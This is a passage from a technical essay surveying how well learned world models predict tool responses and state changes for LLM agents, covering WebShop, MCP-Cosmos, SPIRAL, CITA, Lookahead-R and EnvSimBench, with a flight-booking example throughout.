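The consistency ratio is the success rate of the replayed actions divided by the success rate of the agent acting for real:

*CR = success rate in step 3 ÷ success rate in step 1*

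GPT-4o succeeded on 29.4% of WebShop tasks when it acted directly in the environment. The action sequences it produced in simulation succeeded on 16.5% when replayed there, a ratio of 0.56. Across all seven agents, the Qwen world model had an average ratio of 0.67 in WebShop, compared with 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld and 0.92 in TextWorld. These averages divide the agents' mean replayed success rate by their mean direct success rate, which gives more weight to agents that succeed often. The plain average of the seven WebShop ratios is 0.59.

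Errors add up over a simulated shopping trip, as they did in WebDreamer, but most of them are harmless. The sleepwear purchase takes seven actions. If each predicted page had a 79% chance of being exactly right, all seven would be right only 19% of the time.

The ratio also has a weakness, because it compares totals and ignores which tasks succeeded. Huang and colleagues added a pairwise version, the share of tasks solved for real that are still solved in the replay. The small agent Qwen3-8B solved 29 tasks for real and 24 in the replay, so its ordinary ratio was 0.83. Only 10 tasks were solved both times, so its pairwise ratio was 0.35. Huang and colleagues had turned off random sampling, so chance variation in the agent's choices is unlikely to explain much of the mismatch.

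The ordinary ratio depends heavily on its denominator, GPT-4o's success rate in the real shop. With the same world model and the same version of GPT-4o, the later study found a ratio of 0.92, compared with 0.56 in the earlier one. The replayed actions succeeded about equally often, 17.5% of the time in the later study and 16.5% in the earlier one. The ratio rose mainly because GPT-4o succeeded less often in the real shop, only 19.0% of the time in the later study.

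Huang and colleagues then trained the world model to preserve the agent's behaviour. They rewarded a predicted page if a fixed language model gave the next recorded action about the same probability after that page as after the real one. Exact match only rose from 79.1% to 79.2%, but the number of tasks that succeeded on replay rose from 10 to 14 of 29 for Qwen3-8B and from 29 to 32 of 38 for GPT-4o. The samples are small, but they suggest that a world model can become more useful without reproducing more pages exactly.

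### Starting from real search results

When Li and colleagues started the simulation from real search results, GPT-4o's consistency ratio rose from 56% to nearly 100%. This small change produced the most useful result for ordering tasks and a far larger improvement than any other they found in WebShop, though they report it only for GPT-4o.

Search results are hard to predict because they depend on a catalogue of over a million products, which a 7-billion-parameter model can't memorise in full. When the model simulates a search, it has to fill the page with plausible products. If the agent then chooses one that isn't in the real results, the replay fails at that click, even if the rest of the plan was sensible. Once the agent has a real list, the remaining pages are much easier to predict. Choosing a size, for example, leaves most of the product page unchanged.

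A search changes nothing in the shop, so there is little reason to simulate it. This suggests that agents which book or order things should send read-only calls to the real system and simulate only calls that change state. In the flight example, the agent would look up flights, fares and fees in the real system and use the world model only to predict what `book_flight` would do.

The agent consults the world model at checkout, after browsing the real shop, so the model has to predict only one step from a history of real pages. The average ratio of 0.67 comes from complete shopping trips inside the simulation, so it is weak evidence about how reliable the checkout check is.

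A fare can still change between the search and the booking, so the agent should repeat the most important reads just before it pays.

### What is left to simulate

An agent can catch many mistakes without a world model when it has real pages to work from. *Agentic Critical Training* gives an example of an agent that bought a $55 shirt for a customer whose limit was $50, although the price was on the page.

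The agent in *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) had learned by imitation and followed a fixed sequence of searching, clicking and buying. One line of code comparing the price with the limit would have stopped the purchase. A learned check is more useful for vaguer requirements, such as whether a shirt suits daily wear.

Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, rely on real reads even more heavily. Their procedure, BlackSwan, holds back every state-changing call while the agent looks for reasons not to make it:

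1. The language model states what the call should achieve.
2. It lists specific ways in which the call could be wrong.
3. The agent tests each suspicion against what it has already seen, or makes further read-only calls.
4. If the evidence confirms any suspicion, the agent drops the call and drafts another. Otherwise it executes the call.

On 500 WebShop tasks, BlackSwan raised the success rate of an agent based on Qwen3.5-27B from 38.1% to 50.8%. Only GPT-4-turbo gained as much from the simulated checkout, but the two studies used different agents, so their results can't be compared directly.

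BlackSwan also helped a stronger agent, GLM-5.3-Flash, which improved from 77.5% to 83.5% on the harder tasks in AppWorld, a set of nine simulated apps. The small gains of strong agents in WebShop may therefore reflect the limits of that check or that shop. However, the extra reads and reasoning are expensive. With the three other models Oh and colleagues tested, BlackSwan cost 1.5 to 9.4 times as much as an agent without checks.

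In one AppWorld comparison, the agent completed 81.6% of tasks when it wrote down its suspicions before testing them, and 72.7% when it formed them while testing. Oh and colleagues argue that an agent that does both at once tends to raise only the suspicions it expects to resolve easily.

Reading can't settle some suspicions, such as that the bank will decline the card. BlackSwan then lets the call go ahead. A world model could estimate the risk from past calls, but WebShop doesn't test this, because its purchases never fail for lack of stock or money. It also doesn't test for changes to records that the confirmation page doesn't show.

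### Agents that shop differently

All the WebShop training data came from GPT-4o, and a world model may predict less well for agents that behave differently. Li and colleagues found that consistency was often lower for weak agents, which take actions GPT-4o rarely would. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest consistency ratio in WebShop, 0.16, but this figure seems to come from a single successful replay.

In WebShop, however, the invented search results are a better explanation than unfamiliar behaviour. Unfamiliar behaviour can't be the main problem, because GPT-4o itself had a ratio of only 0.56, lower than GPT-5's 0.61 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0.82.

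To test whether more varied data would help, Li and colleagues turned to SciWorld. They trained one world model on 4,000 trajectories from GPT-4o and another on 1,000 each from GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. They then tested both with four agents that had contributed no data:

| Agent | Ratio, GPT-4o data only | Ratio, mixed data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 1.06 | 1.16 |
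| GPT-4.1 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.92 | 0.82 |

The average ratio rose from 0.83 to 0.91, mostly because of GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4-turbo's ratio also rose, but to a value above 1, which means that the replayed actions did better than the agent acting for real, so the increase is not an improvement in fidelity. The average success rate of the replays rose only from 33.3% to 33.7%. Mixed data therefore seem to help with the weakest agent and make little difference to the others.

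The training data for a purchase check need to cover the mistakes that the agent makes. A model trained on GPT-4o's bad purchases may not detect another agent's, so a developer who replaces the agent should test the check again.

### A shop that costs nothing to use

Li and colleagues could collect about 50,000 failed shopping trips because WebShop ships no goods and charges no cards. Gathering the same data from a live shop would require paying for many unwanted products. The method spares the customer from trial purchases, but only after another agent has made tens of thousands of them in a simulated shop.

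WebShop suggests a way to build such a place. Yao and colleagues copied product pages from Amazon, which only required reading the site, and added their own checkout and scoring program. Agents trained in the copy performed about as well on the real Amazon and eBay sites. An airline or travel agency could build a similar copy of its flights and fares.

It is harder to reproduce what happens after the customer submits payment. A copy made from public pages doesn't show how the seller handles a declined card, a sold-out item or a late cancellation, so a world model trained on it can't learn these responses. The seller has them in its logs, so it is much better placed than an outside developer to train a model that simulates checkout realistically.

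## MCP-Cosmos: rehearsing a whole sequence of tool calls

The WebShop agent browses the real shop and simulates only the purchase. Agents in MCP-Cosmos, a framework from IBM, instead simulate every call in a task before they execute any of them. The framework is built for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a language model to find and call tools offered by outside programs, which are called MCP servers. *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, 2025) puts the number of these servers at more than 10,000.

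Ganapavarapu and Patel (2026), in *MCP-Cosmos*, divide the work into two phases:

1. **Planning.** The agent proposes a call, a world model writes a simulated response, and the agent uses that response to propose the next call. This continues until the agent considers the plan complete or reaches a step limit. The agent then selects the best sequence from everything it has simulated.
2. **Execution.** The program sends the chosen calls to the real tools in order, and a language model writes the final answer from the real responses.

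A simulated response can be a summary, an example of the format or made-up data. The framework has an optional step that revises the rest of the plan when a real call fails. Ganapavarapu and Patel left this step out of their experiments because it was expensive, so their agents carried out each plan as written. In model predictive control, by contrast, an agent executes one call and then plans again from the real response.

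They tested two ways of planning. One, ReAct-Plan-Exec, builds a sequence call by call. The other, SPIRAL-Exec, searches a tree of possible sequences.

### One round of SPIRAL's search

In SPIRAL, which Zhang, Ganapavarapu and colleagues (2026), in *SPIRAL*, presented at the AAAI conference, one language model has three roles. The planner proposes calls, the simulator writes plausible responses, and the critic rates how well each call serves the plan. As in RAP, the program keeps a tree of simulated futures. Each round has four steps:

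1. **Selection.** Starting from the user's request, the program follows the branch that scores highest on RAP's formula, the average reward plus a bonus for rarely tried branches, until it reaches the end of the tree. The weight of the bonus, *w*, is 1.5.
2. **Expansion.** The planner proposes one new call at that point.
3. **Simulation and reflection.** The simulator writes a response to the call, and the critic scores the call.
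4. **Backpropagation.** The program averages the critic's score with a simple validity score, and adds the result to every branch on the path.

In step 3, ordinary Monte Carlo tree search would take random actions until the task ends. SPIRAL looks only one call ahead and relies on the critic for the rest.

Suppose SPIRAL has finished eight of its 50 rounds on the flight request. Five rounds tried plans that begin with `search_flights`, for a total reward of 3.5, and three tried plans that begin by booking a guessed flight, for a total of 1.2. The formula gives 1.67 for the search branch and 1.65 for the guess, so the program follows the search branch. The planner proposes booking the 09:25, and the simulator writes a confirmation. If the validity score is 1 and the critic's score is 0.8, the reward is 0.9, which raises the branch's average from 0.70 to 0.73. Although the average rose, the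 next round goes to the guess, which now scores 1.68 against 1.64 because the program has tried it less often.

Zhang and colleagues tested SPIRAL on TaskBench, a benchmark of multi-step tool plans. With Llama 3.3 70B, removing the simulator reduced accuracy from 97.4% to 69.5% on tasks with Hugging Face tools, and from 98.4% to 92.9% on tasks with everyday services. More rounds did not make up for weaker feedback, as an ordinary tree search scored 89.7% on the Hugging Face tasks with 15 rounds and 89.4% with 50.

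Ganapavarapu and Patel point out that TaskBench relies on static tool definitions and often leaves out the unpredictability of real environments. High accuracy on TaskBench is therefore weak evidence that a plan will work on live tools.

### More accurate calls, fewer completed requests

Ganapavarapu and Patel tested MCP-Cosmos on 24 tasks from *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built on 28 live servers. Each task needs tools from two or three servers. They compared three world models: gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI; Claude Sonnet 4.6; and the much smaller Arctic-AWM-4B. In the main tests, gpt-oss-120b also proposed the tool calls. The experiments produced more than 300 trajectories.

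A language model judge rates six aspects of each run, and the overall score is their average. Task fulfilment measures whether the agent did what the user asked, and parameter accuracy measures whether its calls had the right arguments. The other four cover the evidence for the answer, the choice of tools, the order of dependent calls and efficiency. All scores are out of 100.

| Agent and world model | Overall | Task fulfilment | Parameter accuracy | Real calls per task | Tokens per task |
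|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive, none | 36.1 | 46.8 | 31.3 | 7.0 | 50,000 |
| ReAct-Plan-Exec, gpt-oss-120b | 37.5 | 38.5 | 47.8 | 2.8 | 115,000 |
| ReAct-Plan-Exec, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.4 | 31.4 | 65.9 | 2.7 | 83,000 |
| ReAct-Plan-Exec, Arctic-AWM-4B | 36.4 | 33.7 | 40.4 | 2.3 | 115,000 |
| SPIRAL-Exec, gpt-oss-120b | 44.8 | 32.8 | 61.0 | 2.4 | 90,000 |
| SPIRAL-Exec, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8 | 34.5 | 58.4 | 2.6 | 89,000 |
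| SPIRAL-Exec, Arctic-AWM-4B | 30.1 | 31.6 | 48.4 | 1.5 | 302,000 |

Five of the six planning agents scored higher overall than the reactive agent, but all six did worse on task fulfilment, so the reactive agent would have been the better choice for someone who only wanted the task done. Fulfilment counts for only a sixth of the overall score, and the five made up for the loss with better tool choices and call arguments.

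The planning agents probably fulfilled fewer requests because they had less real information. The reactive agent made 7.0 calls per task and 77.7% of them succeeded, giving it about 5.5 useful responses. The best SPIRAL agent made only 2.4 calls per task. Making so few calls may also have helped its parameter accuracy, since an agent that attempts only the simplest calls has fewer arguments to get wrong.

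The reactive agent was also a weak baseline. In MCP-Bench's own tests, gpt-oss-120b without a world model scored 64.1 for fulfilment and 62.5 for parameter accuracy on the benchmark's 48 multi-server tasks. The 24 tasks in MCP-Cosmos may be harder than average, but SPIRAL's 61.0 for parameter accuracy was no better than the same model's score without simulation.

When Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed the calls, simulation lowered the overall score in every configuration. The reactive agent scored 56.6 overall and 66.6 for fulfilment, while the planning agents scored 36.0–52.1 overall and 41.6–51.0 for fulfilment. But planning reduced real calls from 29.8 per task to between 1.1 and 7.9. It could also save time. SPIRAL took 88 seconds per task with gpt-oss-120b as the world model, compared with 215 for the reactive agent.

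The differences between configurations are uncertain because the samples are small. Five of the six ReAct-Plan-Exec configurations across both planners appear to have covered only 8 to 11 of the 24 tasks, judging by the reported token totals divided by the averages per task.

The agents look up papers, museum objects and cryptocurrency prices, or do calculations. None of the tasks involves a booking or an order, and Ganapavarapu and Patel leave state-changing calls to future work. In these tasks a failed call does little harm, and its error message helps the agent correct the next one. This favours the reactive agent, so the results don't show how the two approaches would compare on airline tasks.

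### A metric that rewards making fewer calls

Ganapavarapu and Patel argue that the standard scores miss the main purpose of a world model, which is to avoid failed and unnecessary calls. They therefore devised a metric called Execution Quality. It averages the tool-call success rate with a score for making few calls:

*(most calls − agent's calls) ÷ (most calls − fewest calls)*

"Most" and "fewest" are the highest and lowest average calls per task among the agents compared. The reactive agent made the most calls, so it scores 0 on this part. SPIRAL with Arctic-AWM-4B made the fewest and scores 100, although it had the lowest overall score.

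Making Execution Quality a quarter of the overall score changes the ranking. That SPIRAL agent rises from 30.1 to 47.6 and overtakes the reactive agent, which rises only from 36.1 to 36.8. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the planner, the best planning agent goes from 4.5 points behind the reactive agent to 8.6 points ahead.

Fewer calls are an advantage if the agent still completes the task, but an agent that gives up early also scores well on this metric. A fairer comparison would count calls only on tasks that both agents completed.

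Tool-call success, the other half of the metric, has a problem too. It rose from 77.7% to exactly 100% in all six planning configurations in the table, and it was also 100% in the six with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as planner. In the published algorithm, the execution record includes only calls that succeeded, so a success rate calculated from it would be 100% however many calls had failed.

Even a genuine 100% would not mean that the calls were right, since an airline confirms unsuitable bookings too.

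### A small model trained to act

Ganapavarapu and Patel describe Arctic-AWM-4B as a purpose-built world model for MCP, and found it less effective than the general-purpose models in most configurations. But its developers, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), trained it to call tools. In *Agent World Model*, they generated 1,000 practice environments made of ordinary code and databases, and used 526 of them for training. That title refers to the environments. The training loss covers the agent's calls but not the tools' responses, so the model never learned to predict a response.

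Arctic-AWM-4B's poor results therefore don't show that small world models are a bad idea. The model that simulated WebShop had only 7 billion parameters, but it had trained on recorded responses. Arctic-AWM-4B also ran on a laptop, while most of the other models ran in the cloud, which helps explain why SPIRAL took 571 seconds per task with it.

### Why a plan built on invented results breaks

Suppose the traveller who wants a morning seat for less than $300 uses an agent that plans every tool call in advance. The agent simulates `search_flights`. The world model has no access to the airline's timetable, so it invents a plausible flight, AX218 at 08:15 for $240. The agent adds `book_flight` for AX218 to the plan. The simulated booking succeeds, and the critic gives the plan a high score.

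In the execution phase, the real search returns the 07:10 flight for $270 plus a $45 fee and the 09:25 flight for $290. The program then sends the next call in the plan, which is still `book_flight` for AX218.

If no such flight exists, the airline rejects the call and the traveller has no seat, even though the search just returned a suitable flight. If AX218 exists but leaves in the evening, the airline accepts the call and charges the card for the wrong flight. An invented price can cause similar harm, like the missed booking fee in the original flight example.

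More search doesn't solve this problem. SPIRAL can compare dozens of plans, but if they all rely on made-up flights, even the best one may not work with the real timetable.

The experiment shows signs of this problem. The planning agents with gpt-oss-120b scored between 20.5 and 36.9 for handling dependent calls, compared with 40.5 for the reactive agent. Ganapavarapu and Patel conclude that simulated planning alone is unlikely to improve this score or task fulfilment much, because both depend on what happens during execution.

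The agent can partly fix this by leaving the flight number blank in the plan and filling it in from the real search. This prevents invented identifiers, but the agent still has to choose between the real flights. The plan could include a rule for choosing, such as "the cheapest morning flight under $300", but that rule would pick the 07:10 flight unless its author had accounted for booking fees.

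It is simpler to stop planning at the first call whose arguments depend on an unknown response, then plan the rest from real search results. Planning from real results also helped in WebShop.

A complete rehearsal is more useful for working out the order of calls. For example, the agent can learn that it must register a passenger before booking a seat, even if the predicted fare is wrong.

### Choosing the next tool without predicting its response

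If the agent mainly needs to know which tool comes next, it may not need a simulated response at all. Li and colleagues make this argument in *Choosing Before Acting*, published in October 2026. They train a model to estimate a single number, the probability that the task will eventually succeed if the agent makes a particular call now:

*V(s, a) = Pr(task succeeds | context s, next call a)*

In the CITA system, a language model proposes three calls at each step, and the value model gives each a value and a confidence. The program multiplies the two, executes the call with the highest product and adds the real response to the context.

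In one example, a student asks the agent to complete an unfinished quiz. After finding the quiz, an ordinary agent tries to list the questions, which fails because it has not started an attempt. CITA gives "start attempt" a score of 0.61 and "list questions" 0.20, so it starts the attempt first. The value model has learned that tasks tend to fail after the wrong choice, though it doesn't predict the error message.

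Li and colleagues found that such mistakes are common and hard to undo. At 49% of the decision points they examined, the language model preferred a tool with a lower success rate than an alternative. Going back one step could not rescue 95% of the failed runs, and going back four steps could not rescue 76%.

Training the value model is difficult because a log shows what happened after the chosen call, but not what would have happened after another one. Li and colleagues built pairs of alternatives from three sources:

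- **Logs.** Sometimes different runs of the same task reach the same point and then use different tools. The share of runs that succeed after each tool gives its value.
- **A graph of tools.** A program counts how often one tool follows another in the logs. It then assigns random success probabilities to tools and to the steps between them, based on these counts, and multiplies them along possible paths. It executes no real tools.
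- **Imagined continuations.** A language model describes what might happen after each of two tools and judges whether the task would succeed. It does this five times per pair.

CITA therefore still uses imagined outcomes, but only to prepare training data. It doesn't have to generate them each time it chooses a call.

The graph was the most useful source. Average task success fell from 49.7% to 38.6% without it, to 39.6% without the logs, and to 43.9% without the imagined continuations. The formula for the graph gives every tool roughly the same average success probability, regardless of its own record, and gives common steps higher probabilities than rare ones. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from knowing the usual order of tools.

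The training loss also focuses on comparisons, because it includes the squared error in the difference between two values as well as the error in each value. Suppose two calls have true values of 0.60 and 0.50. Estimates of 0.54 and 0.56 are close but rank the calls in the wrong order. Estimates of 0.80 and 0.70 are much further off, but they lead to the right choice and their difference is exactly correct. Without the difference term in the loss, average task success fell to 41.9%.

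### How CITA compares with DyMo and WebDreamer

Li and colleagues adapted DyMo and WebDreamer to three benchmarks of multi-step tool use. Tasks need about 13.5 calls each in Toolathlon, about six in TRAJECT-Bench and about three in TOUCAN, but in TOUCAN the agent has to choose from more than 15,000 tools. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over agents based on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

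| Agent | Toolathlon | TOUCAN | TRAJECT-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 24.1 | 33.5 | 27.3 | 28.3 |
| DyMo, adapted | 25.5 | 27.5 | 26.2 | 26.4 |
| WebDreamer, adapted | 35.6 | 27.1 | 42.7 | 35.1 |
| CITA | 46.4 | 50.7 | 52.0 | 49.7 |

CITA was also faster than WebDreamer, at 4.8 seconds per task compared with 11.9, because it scores calls without writing out their consequences.

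Part of CITA's lead comes from training, since the value model also supplies rewards for reinforcement learning. When Li and colleagues limited CITA to one candidate call at a time, it still succeeded on 42.8% of tasks. Comparing candidates therefore accounts for about 7 points of its 15-point lead over WebDreamer. Unlike the original, the adapted DyMo ranks calls by a predicted summary of the task's progress as well as by their validity.

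A language model rated tasks as complete, partly complete or incomplete, and the success rates include both complete and partly complete tasks. An agent that found the right flight but never booked it might therefore pass. All calls ran in a tool simulator, so the results don't show how CITA would perform on live services.

For bookings, the main limitation is that CITA's training pairs always compare different tools. They can teach the model to search before booking, but they give it little help choosing between the 07:10 flight and the 09:25, the choice that matters most to the traveller, because both use `book_flight`. CITA was weaker on arguments in general. On average, only 52% of arguments passed a check of whether they suited the tool and the state of the task.

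The value estimates were also less reliable on long tasks. The correlation between predicted and observed differences in value was 0.90 on TOUCAN but only 0.31 on Toolathlon.

Li and colleagues' results support their argument that an agent can often choose its next tool without fully predicting the response. But a predicted response is useful in ways that a single number isn't. If a world model predicts a charge of $315, a program can compare it with the limit, and the traveller can see why the agent rejected the flight. If the traveller then raises the limit to $320, the prediction still applies and only the score changes, whereas a value of 0.3 would have to be estimated again.

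### Predicting failure, delay and usefulness

A compromise is to predict a few properties of the response that matter for the decision. *Lookahead-R* (Wu, Guo and Li, 2026) does this for finding a suitable tool among thousands. Its world model, based on Llama 3 8B, estimates how likely each call is to fail, how useful it will be, and whether it will be instant, fast or slow, or will time out. It also writes a short simulated response, such as an error message about a missing argument. The search keeps this text as context for later steps, but ranks tools by the three estimates and the model's initial preference.

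To collect training data, the team had a language model invent plausible arguments for each tool. They ran the calls in a sandbox and recorded whether each one worked and how long it took. Another language model graded how useful the responses were.

The system chose far fewer failing tools when it predicted whether calls would fail. In a test on 1,000 requests, the full system chose a failing tool for 4.1% of them, compared with 28.3% when the search assumed that every call would succeed. Shuffling the delay labels raised the failure rate only slightly, to 5.8%, but increased the average delay from 680 to 1,120 milliseconds.

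The gain over other ways of finding tools was smaller. On the hardest requests, Lookahead-R scored 91.4 for the quality of its top five suggestions, compared with 90.2 for ToolGen, a system that selects tools without simulating them. On requests that needed only one tool, ToolGen scored higher, at 92.7 to Lookahead-R's 89.8.

Lookahead-R treats a failed call as the worst outcome, as bad as using up the entire time budget. That makes sense for lookups, but a booking agent would need to score outcomes differently. A rejected booking usually delays the traveller by only a few seconds, but booking the wrong flight can cost hundreds of dollars even when the call succeeds quickly. The model would need to predict the total charge and whether the traveller could still cancel.

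## EnvSimBench: a plausible reply with the wrong database behind it

The world models in MCP-Cosmos generate only the tool's reply, which is all the agent would see. But a booking also changes records that the reply doesn't mention, and those records can affect later calls. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can predict both what a tool would reply and what it would store, checking each answer against a real run of the tool.

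### Predicting one call with the full state in view

The test uses 167 small Python programs, each with its own stored data, for tasks such as equipment loans, one-time passwords and property bookings. GPT-4o-mini acted as the agent while a program recorded every call, its reply, and the data before and after. Liu and colleagues selected 400 of these calls. In 100 of them the stored data stay the same, in 20 because the tool returns an error and in 80 even though the call succeeds. The other 300 make between one and twelve changes.

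For each call, EnvSimBench gives the language model the complete stored data, the tool's code, and the call's arguments. This is an unusually easy version of the problem, because an AI agent booking a flight for a traveller would have neither the airline's code nor its database. The model also doesn't have to work out the current state from a long history, as it would in a simulation over many turns.

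The model writes a reply and a list of changes. Each change names a record to add, modify or delete, and gives the new value if there is one. A program applies the list to the old data and computes two scores:

*Feedback Match = 1 if the predicted reply equals the real reply, otherwise 0*

*Config Match = 1 if the predicted data after the call equal the real data, otherwise 0*

Both scores are all or nothing. A model that gets eleven of twelve changes right has a Config Match of 0.

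### A booking with five changes

Suppose the agent is considering booking the 09:25 flight for $290. If it books, the airline's code creates a reservation, reduces the seat count by one, charges the card, adds two loyalty points per dollar and writes a log entry.

| Record | Before | After the real call | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservation | None | One seat, 09:25 | One seat, 09:25 |
| Seats left | 4 | 3 | 3 |
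| Charge to the card | None | $290 | $290 |
| Loyalty points | 1,200 | 1,780 | 1,490 |
| Log entry | None | Booking at 10:42:07 | None |

The world model predicts the reply "Booking confirmed, $290 charged", which is exactly what the airline returns, so Feedback Match is 1. Config Match is 0 because the predicted database has two errors that don't show in the reply. The model assumed the more common rate of one point per dollar and left out the log entry.

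### Results for seven models

Liu and colleagues tested seven large models from late 2025 and early 2026. The main results are with reasoning turned off, and an appendix gives results with it turned on. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Model | State, no changes | Reply, with changes | State, with changes | State, with changes, reasoning on | Reply, five changes | State, five changes |
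|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 | 68.7 | 10.0 | 19.0 | 74 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 100 | 64.3 | 23.0 | 24.7 | 60 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 75.7 | 22.7 | 22.7 | 74 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 72.7 | 22.7 | 24.0 | 80 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 | 12.0 | 17.3 | 19.7 | 22 | 0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 99 | 21.3 | 22.7 | 22.3 | 26 | 2 |
| GLM-5 | 100 | 81.7 | 21.3 | 22.0 | 90 | 2 |

The seven models scored 32.5–42.3% overall. When a call changed nothing, they predicted the state correctly 97–100% of the time, depending on the subgroup, but a program that always answered "no changes" would score 100% on these calls and 25% on the whole benchmark. When a call did change the data, the models were right 10–23% of the time, and with exactly five changes none got above 4%.

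Reasoning nearly doubled DeepSeek's score on calls that changed data but barely affected the others.

Liu and colleagues report that, for four of the models, 50–64% of the failed predictions with three or more changes came with a correct reply. Their appendix gives figures for each number of changes, and these imply a higher share, 61–79% of the failures with three to six changes. The lower range fits these figures if it is a share of all predictions with three or more changes, not just the failed ones.

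Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 scored low on replies largely because they often left out the structure around the message, such as the field that marks success or failure. Liu and colleagues suggest that these two may be safer simulators, because a mismatched reply makes the error visible. But on calls that returned an error, Claude got every state right and only 15% of the replies, so a mismatch would often be a false alarm.

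There seem to be no EnvSimBench results for later models. Researchers have tested DeepSeek's newer V4 models on similar tasks, with better results in some of them.

### Missed side effects

The models were especially likely to omit new records. In failed predictions with three or more changes, they missed 68–79% of the additions the real calls made. For example, a call to return borrowed equipment updates four fields and writes a log record. Most models left out the log record, even though the code that writes it was in the prompt.

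*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024) had already reported this weakness in GPT-4. When something in a text game changed, the model was right at most 59.9% of the time, and it tended to miss changes that the player's action didn't directly cause.

Business software can have far more side effects than these small programs. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a working copy of ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for jobs such as IT support. It contained more than 4,000 business rules, which change records automatically when certain conditions hold. In one example, a single action on a support ticket led to 88 recorded changes in four tables. The models tested consistently predicted too few changes.

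### Errors in following the code

Sometimes the model predicts what a tool of that kind would normally do instead of what this one does. In the equipment example, four models gave the item the same plausible status, one that appears nowhere in the code. In another case, the stored data listed a task as "in progress" and the call marked it as completed. DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted an error because the task was "already completed". Gemini and MiniMax also predicted errors, but with different invented reasons.

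Invented refusals can harm planning more than a missing log entry. Four models rejected a call that added three wildlife sightings, and three of those models objected to valid latitudes, such as 38.75. If a world model invents a reason why `book_flight` would fail, the agent may pass over the best flight and never learn of the mistake, because it never sends the call.

A program can catch some of these errors before a simulation continues. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) list the fields each action may write, and their simulator rejects any other update. This would stop a booking from changing another customer's record. It wouldn't catch a plausible but wrong value in a permitted field, or a missing log entry unless a further rule required one.

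### Values that no model could know

Some values don't exist until the tool runs. One call checks a one-time password and makes five changes, including recording the time of verification. Qwen3.5 was the only model that listed all five, but its predicted time was 34 seconds off, so its Config Match was 0. Identifiers cause the same problem when the tool generates them from the clock. In the equipment example, GPT-5.4 was the only model to get all four field updates right, but it failed because it had to guess the key of the new log record.

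Values of this kind appeared in 23–28% of the failures on calls with three or more changes, so most of those failures have other causes. Even if these values were the only error in every case where they appeared, forgiving them would raise GPT-5.4's score on such calls from 19% to at most 42%, and DeepSeek's from 8% to at most 30%. But they still limit what reasoning can achieve, because a model cannot infer the exact second at which a call will run.

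On a live booking site, other customers also change the data, so a world model can at best give a probability that a seat is still free. EnvSimBench doesn't test this because each program runs on its own from a known starting state. It also uses the same score for errors that don't harm the traveller, such as a wrong log time, and errors that can cause a booking to fail, such as a wrong seat count.

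### Partial credit instead of exact matches

Sethumadhavan Nair, Bechard and colleagues (2026), in *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?*, avoid much of this harshness. Their test, CascadeBench, asks models to predict changes in ServiceNow but ignores timestamps and system identifiers. It also gives partial credit through the overlap between the predicted and real changes:

*overlap = changes in both lists ÷ changes in either list*

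In the flight example, the model predicted four changes and got three right. The predicted and actual lists contain six different changes in total, because the right and wrong numbers of points count separately. The overlap is 3 ÷ 6, or 50%. A looser version gives credit for the right field even if the value is wrong, and would score the prediction 4 ÷ 5, or 80%.

GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and two Claude models scored 38–42% on the strict overlap measure and 58–62% on the looser one when the prompt included the relevant business rules. Without the rules, they scored about 10% on the strict measure. Exact matching therefore makes the EnvSimBench results look worse than partial credit would, but models still make many errors when harmless details are ignored.

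Language models can do much better in a simpler system. Mishra, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems*, built a small ServiceNow system with nine tables and 25 business rules, none of them random. Their agent, which had access to the rule definitions, changed records, watched the effects and wrote down the rules it found. One rule says that when an approval is rejected, its sequence number becomes 99. Three models used these notes to predict the effects of new actions. The overlap between predicted and actual effects ranged from 76% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 90% for Gemma-4-31B. Gemma-4-31B scored only 38% on CascadeBench with the rules supplied.

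The two tests differ in several ways, so it is hard to say which difference accounts for the gap. Short, explicit rules probably help, and an airline can supply them by giving the world model a written list of what a booking changes.

### A cliff or a slope?

Liu and colleagues call the drop in accuracy a "state-change cliff". Some of the original groups are too small to show how accuracy falls as the number of changes rises. Only four calls made twelve changes and only five made nine, so one prediction could move a score by 20 points or more. The team later made a larger set with 100 calls for each number of changes. The table gives the range of correct states across the seven models when run without reasoning.

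| Number of changes | Calls in the original test | Original | Larger set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 36–72% | 53–81% |
| 2 | 25 | 8–28% | 22–39% |
| 3 | 50 | 24–36% | 0–30% |
| 4 | 50 | 6–30% | 11–19% |
| 5 | 50 | 0–4% | 1–6% |
| 6 | 50 | 0–8% | 3–9% |
| 7 | 16 | 6–50% | 6–24% |
| 8–12 | 34 | 3–21% | 0–6% |

Calls with many changes are hard in the larger set too, but accuracy doesn't fall steadily and recovers at seven changes in both sets. In the original test, most of the successes with seven or more changes came from calls that repeat one simple change. For example, blocking a holiday home for ten days adds ten calendar entries that differ only in the date. The password check makes only five changes, but each follows a different rule. The number of separate rules therefore probably predicts difficulty better than the number of changes.

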